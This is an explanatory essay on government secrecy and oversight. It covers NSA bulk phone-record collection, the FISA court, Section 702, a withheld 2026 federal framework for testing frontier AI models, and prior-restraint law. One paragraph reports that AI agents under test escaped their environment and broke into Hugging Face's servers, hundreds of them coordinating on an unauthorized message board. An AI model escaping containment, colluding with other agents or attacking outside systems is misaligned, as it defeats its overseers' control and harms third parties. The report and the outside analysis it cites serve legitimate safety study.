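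In May 2006, the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order phone companies to hand over records of all their customers' calls every day. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. The request relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law that allowed orders for business records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. The court heard only from the government, as judges normally do when police ask for a search warrant. But a judge considering a warrant examines the evidence against one suspect, who can challenge the search later at trial, while this request required the court to decide what a statute meant for nearly everyone with a telephone.

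Almost none of the calls in the NSA's bulk collection of phone records were related to terrorism. The government argued that the whole collection was still relevant because analysts needed a complete set of records to find a suspect's unknown contacts. It compared the orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can include many innocent documents. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the argument in 2006 without a written opinion and did not issue a full one until August 2013. An opposing lawyer could have replied that a subpoena is limited to a particular investigation and period, and that if every call record is relevant, the relevance requirement excludes nothing.

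The court allowed analysts to search the records only with a phone number that they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But in January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. Judge Walton found that the government had repeatedly misdescribed the program to the court and that its safeguards had never worked effectively. For the next six months he required the NSA to get the court's approval for nearly every search.

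Walton acted firmly once he learned of the violation, but it had already lasted more than two and a half years, and the court learned of it from the same department whose descriptions it had been relying on.

### Renewing a law with a secret meaning

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The public could not know that the court had interpreted the word "relevant" in the law's public text to cover everyone's phone records. Before each vote, the executive branch prepared a classified paper about the program for all members of Congress to read in a secure room. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not tell the other representatives that they could read the paper. It held briefings instead, but dozens of newly elected members may have voted without knowing what they were renewing. James Sensenbrenner, the main House author of the PATRIOT Act, said after the program became public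 that he had never intended the law to allow it.

Members who read the paper were not allowed to explain it to voters. During the 2011 debate Ron Wyden, who had served on the Senate Intelligence Committee for a decade, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act. He was not allowed to say which part of the law he meant or mention telephones. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say on the floor, so Wyden could have described the program there without going to prison, but the Senate could have removed him from the committee or expelled him.

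On March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and invited him to correct his answer afterward, but he did not. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so publicly without revealing the classified program.

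Clapper later called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could give. He then apologized to the committee and said he had been thinking of a different program. Officials regularly offer to answer questions about classified subjects in private, and Clapper could have done so, although being asked in public puts a witness in a difficult position because even refusing to answer can hint at the truth. The Justice Department never charged him.

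### What changed after June 2013

On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had taken a large number of classified documents. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

Wyden could now name the program and dispute its value in public. But the House initially kept the program, voting 217 to 205 in July 2013 against an amendment to cut off its funding.

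The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members, gave legislators much better evidence. Congress had created the board on the 9/11 Commission's advice, but the Senate confirmed its first full-time chairman only a month before the leak. Its members had security clearances and could examine the cases in which officials said the phone records had helped. In January 2014 they reported that they knew of no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a terrorist group in Somalia.

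Officials had told the public that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 plots, a figure that combined the phone records program with others. Three of the board's five members also concluded that the phone records program was illegal. The other two disagreed, and one of them, Rachel Brand, argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test because the records could also quickly show that a foreign plot had no American connection. This benefit is real but modest for a database of this size. The board did not oppose all surveillance, and in July it judged a different program, which targets foreigners abroad, to be valuable and largely lawful.

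The leak also let opponents of the program argue against it in court. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. The American Civil Liberties Union could prove that the NSA had its records because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order, which the government had acknowledged as genuine. In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection because the government's interpretation of relevance was too broad for the statute. The judges also rejected the argument that Congress had approved bulk collection by renewing the law, since the public and many members of Congress had not known about it.

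Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. Under the act, phone companies would keep the call records, and the NSA would have to request them using a specific term such as a phone number. The act also required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless the court found an appointment inappropriate. Officials had to review the court's important opinions for public release.

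These reforms had some effect. In 2018 outside lawyers helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were inadequate. A review court agreed, the FBI changed its rules, and the government published the opinions in 2019. The NSA shut down the replacement phone records program the same year, after companies repeatedly sent it records it was not entitled to have.

### Jewel v. NSA

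AT&T customers had less success. In 2008, Carolyn Jewel and other customers sued the NSA with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, alleging that the agency had copied their internet traffic and phone records. They had documents from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who described a secret room in San Francisco where a device copied the traffic. The government invoked the state secrets privilege.

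Judge Jeffrey White examined classified evidence in private and dismissed the remaining claims in *Jewel v. NSA* in 2019. He concluded that the plaintiffs could not show, without secret evidence, that the government had collected their communications, and that the case could not continue without endangering national security. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, could describe the equipment that copied internet traffic, but he did not know what the government did with the copies. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022. After almost fourteen years of litigation, no court had ruled on whether the program as a whole was legal.

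The outcomes differed largely because the government had confirmed the order to Verizon's subsidiary but had never confirmed AT&T's role. A leak alone was therefore not always enough to get a ruling. The Supreme Court had also held in *Fazaga*, the 2022 mosque surveillance case, that FISA's private review procedure does not override the state secrets privilege.

### Did the overseers approve?

Defenders of the programs say the system worked as Congress designed it. Hayden told the inspectors general that no legislator in any briefing had suggested stopping the president's program. More than a dozen judges renewed the phone records orders over thirty times, and Congress twice renewed the law behind them. In the defenders' view, Snowden overrode a decision that elected officials and judges had made lawfully, and he also exposed legitimate foreign spying.

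Critics reply that oversight became effective only after Edward Snowden illegally leaked classified documents in June 2013. The congressional intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had by then known about the bulk collection of phone records for seven years, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review, the Second Circuit's ruling and Congress's vote to end the collection all came after the leak.

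The critics have the better case on the phone records. The judges who approved the program heard only one side, and nobody independent had tested its usefulness. Evidence that legislators agreed is also weak, because it depends on memories of closed meetings. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said that congressional leaders had agreed at a meeting in March 2004 that the president's program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who were there, denied it. HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* reported that Jane Harman, formerly the House committee's senior Democrat, said Gonzales had told her there were no other undisclosed intelligence activities. Hayden insisted in the same article that top members had been well informed.

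Some checks worked despite the secrecy. Goldsmith and Philbin forced changes in 2004, and Walton did so in 2009, without any leak. They could compare the program with the law or with the court's own orders, which was much easier than deciding from a briefing whether the program was needed.

### The secret opinion of 2026

In 2008 Congress passed Section 702 of FISA, which replaced part of Bush's program with surveillance under the FISA court's supervision. The NSA can target foreigners abroad through American communications companies without an order for each person, and the court reviews the general procedures once a year. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, put the number of targets in 2024 at more than 291,000, over three times as many as ten years earlier. The NSA also collects what Americans say to these targets, and the FBI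 can search for it without a warrant.

The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein (2026) testified in January that the true number might be much higher because the FBI did not track all its searches. In 2025, a trial court in New York ruled that the government needed a warrant for such searches. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March, while the case was on appeal, that this court was the first to rule that way.

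The last full renewal of Section 702, in 2024, let the leaders of both chambers and of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend the surveillance court's hearings. It also expanded the range of businesses that the government can force to help with surveillance. Wyden says that officials have kept their interpretation of the expansion secret. He also says that a second secret interpretation of Section 702 affects Americans' privacy, and that the public "will be stunned" when it comes out. He cannot describe it publicly, as was the case with his warning in 2011, but he has been right before. In April he left a classified explanation in a secure room for other senators, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

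On March 17, 2026, the court issued a classified opinion that found major problems with how the government was following the rules. In a letter published in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden), Senate Intelligence Committee chairman Tom Cotton and vice chairman Mark Warner wrote that they expected the opinion to be released within 15 days. Cotton also warned Wyden of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material," The Intercept (2026) reported. The administration missed the May 15 deadline. On June 3, Wyden (2026) urged senators to read another classified letter, which described the abuses, before voting.

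Courts and agencies often take several months to publish such opinions, so some delay was normal. But the USA FREEDOM Act was meant to let legislators debate surveillance with the court's important rulings already public, and that did not happen. In October, Laperruque argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the continued secrecy was itself illegal.

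The privacy board also could not repeat its work of 2014, because President Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member and no quorum. Walton, the judge who had restricted the phone records program in 2009, ruled that May that two of the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then waited for the Supreme Court, which decided in June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. In November, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*,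 but the Supreme Court's decision makes that harder. Members whom the president can fire may hesitate to report that one of the president's programs is useless.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Democratic support for renewal collapsed over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting intelligence chief. Some of that support later returned. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to renew it through the annual defense bill.

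Surveillance under FISA Section 702 has continued despite the provision's lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. The current approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

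## The unpublished federal framework for testing frontier AI models, 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the director of the National Security Agency to decide how good an AI model must be at attacking computer systems before the government asks to examine it ahead of release. By August, officials had written the rules for these examinations and gone through them with a group of AI companies. They declined to publish the rules, although the president's order had not made them classified. Voters can read only the order, which left officials to work out most of the rules, whereas in the dispute over phone records they could read the statute that the surveillance court had secretly interpreted.

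### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, published by the White House, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process," a set of secret tests of models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers and the head of the agency that defends civilian government networks. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate."

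The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model it was building would be covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," organizations that would get it early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The company could also help choose these partners. The public release could therefore come more than a month after the government first got access.

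The order also provides that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or permit for releasing AI models. This limit applies only to Section 3 and does not restrict officials' other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot sue under it. The order also does not require any report to Congress.

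### What officials classified and what they simply withheld

The order's text classifies only the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, and people outside the government expected to read it. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline, but would not describe it. The official said the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

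Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the first to comment on a draft of the framework. On August 4, White House staff reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish it. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

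Some of the contents leaked the same day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government would hold a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who used it.

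According to leaked details of the framework, officials from various parts of the administration would carry out each review, so a congressional committee would have no single agency head to question about a bad decision. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. If companies follow that advice, they could use a model internally for months without government review.

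The secrecy also makes the framework less useful to the government, because companies can choose whether to take part. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether a company that joined could share its model with foreign governments.

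### The senators' requests

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3, asking officials to explain the current policy on limiting access to advanced AI models. *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026) names them as Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. The letter, which Sen. Schiff's office published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), went to six people, including three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff, possibly because the senators did not know who was in charge.

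Two of the five would normally be among the first in Congress to hear about a secret program. Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight, and Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Yet they were asking basic questions about a document that staff at Meta and Nvidia were about to review. The administration could argue that a voluntary arrangement with private companies falls outside the laws that require agencies to inform these committees.

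The senators also called for legislation. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, they wrote that a rigorous and predictable way of evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework." A statute would at least be public, and Congress could include reporting requirements in it.

In September, Chuck Schumer requested a classified briefing that would have reached all senators, far more people than a Gang of Eight briefing. But senators could not have repeated what they heard, and they would not have received the framework's text to study with their staff.

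*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 9 that pressure had also come from outside Congress, with more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asking Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the administration had still not released the framework.

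Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, two more Democratic senators, wrote to the Treasury on September 28 about the secret testing. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they wrote again the following week to ask whether the industry had influenced the rules. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑"大厂"影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, a Chinese-language article by 李, summarizes the second letter more fully. The senators cited press reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, had drafted a much stricter plan in May. Under that plan, the government would have evaluated each frontier model for 60 days, and selected users would then have tested it for another 75 days. Officials could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks.

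According to the senators, the plan became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The government's testing period then fell from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly took their concerns to Trump. When an agency proposes an ordinary regulation, it usually publishes a draft and the comments it receives, so others can see who asked for what. Companies often persuade officials to soften those rules too, sometimes rightly.

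Warren and Blumenthal asked for the drafts, meeting records, and a 31-question survey that the cyber office had reportedly sent to companies. They also asked which risks the tests covered and what officials would do if a model failed. They set a deadline of October 19, but it had no legal force because Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own.

### Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director

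On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the national cyber office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the participants, and the terms on which they had joined. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the requests did not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

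The requests also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under another part of the order. It lets agencies and companies coordinate how they find and fix software flaws. The White House had announced it on July 14 in a short press release that did not name any participating companies.

The cyber office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources." The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way, and the other two agencies did not respond. The group sued in federal trial court in Washington on September 1 and asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and an answer by September 30.

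Protect Democracy's lawyers argued that the records would soon lose their value. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and each release could bring another review under rules that outsiders could not examine. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) added that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

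The science office answered first, with 132 pages. Almost everything in them was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus. Marcus could learn little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories of records to four. They also reached an agreement that month, probably on a schedule for the remaining records, since the group's lead lawyer had just told Marcus she expected one.

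The government gave its main answer on Friday, October 30, twelve weeks after the request and four days before the midterm elections. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. It also provided an index, which agencies use in these lawsuits to describe each record without revealing its contents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on November 2. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarizes the index and the accompanying letter.

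| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged internal communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

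The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Either companies joined without written terms, the search missed the terms, or another office holds them.

Messages to the labs show that officials were already clearing trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September, while Protect Democracy waited for a reply. The system was therefore in use before its rules were finished.

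### Do the government's grounds hold up?

The national security claim applies only to properly classified records, so it is hard to reconcile with what the White House official implied in August. If the framework was already classified on August 4, everyone from the companies who reviewed it needed a security clearance. If it was not, officials must have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested a document. The messages about trusted partners raise the same problem because they also went to private companies.

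A third possibility is that a few lines of the framework were secret all along, for instance because they state the threshold. But the law requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government maintains that it cannot separate anything in the 60 pages. In its letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches neither the Secret nor the Top Secret standard.

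The cybersecurity law is an odd fit for the framework because it protects information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government, and officials wrote the framework themselves. The law applies more plausibly to the names of the trusted partners, which the government says came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

The privilege for internal communications depends partly on whether the framework was final. Courts generally let agencies withhold the discussions that lead to a decision, so that officials can speak frankly, but not the rules an agency has adopted. The White House said the framework was complete, which supports Protect Democracy's case. But *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the August 4 meeting as a review of the current draft. The government has also claimed a separate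 privilege for communications with the president, which can cover final documents.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims as of November 6. They are easier for a judge to check than the claims about stealth aircraft in the A-12 case, because the judge can read the seven pages in private and ask who classified them and when. A similar question might have exposed the downgraded accident report in *Reynolds*. But judges tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm, and even a quick ruling could lead to a long appeal.

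### How far the case for secrecy goes

The government has a strong case for hiding the tests themselves. A useful cyber benchmark contains realistic tasks, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, and some may rely on unfixed flaws. Publishing them would help attackers directly. It would also spoil the tests, because developers could train models on the questions. Detailed results could show criminals which model to steal or misuse, and a rival state how far ahead American companies are.

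The case for hiding the threshold is weaker but still reasonable. A developer who knows the threshold could keep a model's test scores just below it. But officials may share their assessments with developers, who have the most reason to manipulate the scores, so classification mainly keeps the number from foreign governments and the public. Classification might also prevent the engineers best able to spot a bad test from ever seeing it. One critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most staff at AI labs do not have clearances.

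These arguments apply to little of the framework. A hacker gains little from learning that the government logs who uses a model, or that a company may ask for a ruling on whether its model is covered. Officials could black out the security arrangements at particular sites and publish the rest.

OpenAI was more open about a serious failure. In July, AI agents it was testing broke out of their environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack. The same day, two independent groups it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

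In its complaint, Protect Democracy uses this episode to illustrate the harm of secrecy. Outside researchers now know a good deal about how the agents behaved but cannot tell whether the government's review tests for such behavior. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose what to release, and a description of one attack is less sensitive than a reusable test. Still, the episode suggests that people can discuss dangerous capabilities in some detail without publishing instructions for using them.

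Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide. An organization with early access to a powerful hacking tool is an attractive target for thieves, and companies have a fair interest in keeping their customer lists private. But favoritism would be easiest to hide in the choice of partners. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner imagines the government approving early access for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, though he gives no evidence that anything like this has happened. The government could guard against favoritism by publishing its selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and by giving the names to congressional committees in private.

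Secrecy about the legal basis is the hardest to defend, because knowing which statute officials rely on doesn't help an attacker. The only record the government identified on this point is the draft order of May 24, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. Lawyers' advice on a draft is normally confidential, but this draft predates the signed order by nine days, and an agency can state its legal position without publishing the advice behind it.

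A truly voluntary program needs little legal authority, since officials may invite companies to cooperate. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the order cites no statute that would support mandatory review, and argued that courts would quickly block such a requirement without one. Conner, however, describes the program as voluntary "in name only." On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

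OpenAI may have agreed willingly. Conner accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a dangerous model and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But a company that has just watched officials cut off a competitor's product has good reason to accept a request. If companies feel unable to refuse, the program works much like licensing, which Congress has not authorized. Outsiders cannot judge how much pressure companies face without seeing what the government asks of them under the framework and what happens to those that decline.

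### The testing center and the outside auditors

The independence of the people running the tests matters more if the public cannot see the rules. The Commerce Department's center for AI testing is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, describes the center as an independent division of the department.

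An informal arrangement is difficult to oversee, though there may be a harmless explanation for it, since several agencies share the work and someone has to coordinate them. The Commerce Department still answers to its usual congressional committees, but they may question its officials about decisions that White House staff have shaped. Presidents readily claim executive privilege for their own staff, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House offices that only advise the president. The center's staff may also hesitate to report a result that embarrasses the administration, whereas the privacy board that reviewed the phone records program did not answer to the officials running it.

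The White House has also turned to auditors outside the government. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

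Good auditors could give Congress an account from experts who do not work for the agency in charge, which it has lacked in most disputes over secret technology. Whether they do will depend on what they are allowed to see and who reads their findings. A company that hires an auditor can usually influence both, and a voluntary commitment gives Congress no right to the results. In their October letter, Warren and Blumenthal called the accord industry-led self-regulation. They cited reports that Zuckerberg had played a central part in shaping it, and argued that a promise Trump calls morally binding cannot replace an enforceable rule.

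Such promises can still have legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written after the Democrats' victory in November, the law firm WilmerHale warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects more congressional investigations in the coming year and suggests that companies review their past dealings with the government before the new Congress meets.

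When the new Democratic committee chairs seek documents in 2027, they may do better to start with the AI labs than with the White House. The labs received the 28 messages about trusted partners, and some of them probably have copies of the framework. A company cannot claim executive privilege, but it may argue that classification or a nondisclosure agreement prevents disclosure. The classification argument would be weak against a committee whose members and staff can lawfully see classified material, and a private agreement does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a congressional subpoena.

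## Judicial review when a private party holds the secret

In most lawsuits over secret technology, the government was protecting information it had produced itself, but frontier AI comes from companies. Officials may want to stop a company from publishing a method or selling a model, or to punish it for refusing a contract, and the company may understand the technology better than they do. Courts have heard only a few such disputes. The best known began in 1979 with a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

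### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wanted to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He read textbooks and encyclopedias, toured weapons plants, interviewed scientists and worked out the basic design for himself. His editors at *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, thought the article would show that nuclear secrecy did more to prevent public debate than to stop other countries from building bombs.

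In February 1979 the magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, which is secret by statute no matter who produces it, and offered to rewrite the article. The editors refused. In March the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which lets it ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb would still take a large industrial effort. But he found that Morland had brought together ideas that had not appeared together in public, and that these might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He also saw no reason voters needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

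Warren then weighed the risk that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press against the risk that wrongly allowing it might contribute to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This reasoning is understandable in a judge who had to decide within weeks, but it would justify almost any order. If officials can describe a large enough catastrophe, even a small chance of it will outweigh the right to publish, and some predictions about AI involve catastrophes at least as large.

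Warren heard experts from both sides, which the judges in *Reynolds* never did. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, supported the government, while other physicists swore that the ideas were already available. The magazine could find people to dispute the government's account because the government had no monopoly on the underlying physics. Secrecy still hampered the magazine's defense because its lawyers, who had security clearances, could not discuss parts of the case with its editors, who had none.

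The magazine appealed. A researcher then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified it by mistake. Chuck Hansen, a California programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, later described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

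The appeals court had heard arguments only days earlier and never ruled, so no higher court has decided whether the government can suppress nuclear information that a private person worked out from public sources. Warren's injunction lasted almost six months. It shows that a trial judge may grant one, but it is a weak precedent for granting another.

### Prior restraint and AI research

An order like Warren's is a prior restraint, which forbids publication before it happens. Courts distrust these orders more than punishment afterward, because the public never sees the suppressed material. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that prior restraints might be allowed in a few cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

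The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. The majority did not agree on one rationale. Later courts have often used Justice Potter Stewart's, under which the test is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Warren thought Morland's article met that test. He also pointed out that Congress had specifically outlawed disclosing nuclear weapons data, while the Pentagon Papers were historical and not covered by any comparable statute.

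Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this law to a proposal to classify AI research wherever it is done. They conclude that this would be a "classic prior restraint" and that the largest obstacle would be meeting the narrow test for justifying such a restraint. Both work for organizations concerned with dangerous AI and consider classification a sound policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

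The amount of protection would depend on what the government tried to restrict:

- **Academic research** has the strongest claim, because courts have long protected academic freedom.
- **Commercial research** probably has some protection too, although courts may treat it as a less protected kind of speech.
- **Algorithms** are probably protected.
- **Model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, probably are not.

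The distinction between algorithms and weights comes partly from a dispute in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without the export license that the government required. A trial judge treated software as speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit declined to treat object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, the same way because it does not communicate with people. Mark and Scher caution that the case does not bind later courts. But if judges follow its reasoning, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a scientist from explaining how to train one.

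The test of direct and immediate harm fits AI research poorly. A paper on a cheaper training method might save another developer several months, but any disaster would depend on what that developer then built and how people used it. Any disaster from Morland's article also depended on what others built and how they used it, yet Warren granted the injunction. He could assume that everyone in court agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas a judge asked to suppress a training method would have to decide whether to believe a forecast on which AI researchers disagree.

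According to Mark and Scher, Congress would also have to pass a new statute before agencies could run such a scheme, and the Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model. The existing classification order does not cover purely private research.

The First Amendment protects people who want to publish, but it doesn't help a reader find out what a company is hiding, and the leading labs already keep many of their best methods secret. The strongest challenge to a classification law would come from a university scientist or a company that releases its models openly, while a lab that was glad to have information kept from its competitors might not challenge the law at all.

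### Secrecy orders on patents

The government has suppressed private inventions for decades under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. Orders last up to a year, but the government can keep renewing them. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

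More than 6,000 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2022, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists collects. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, so the number of private inventors barred against their will from disclosing their inventions is much smaller.

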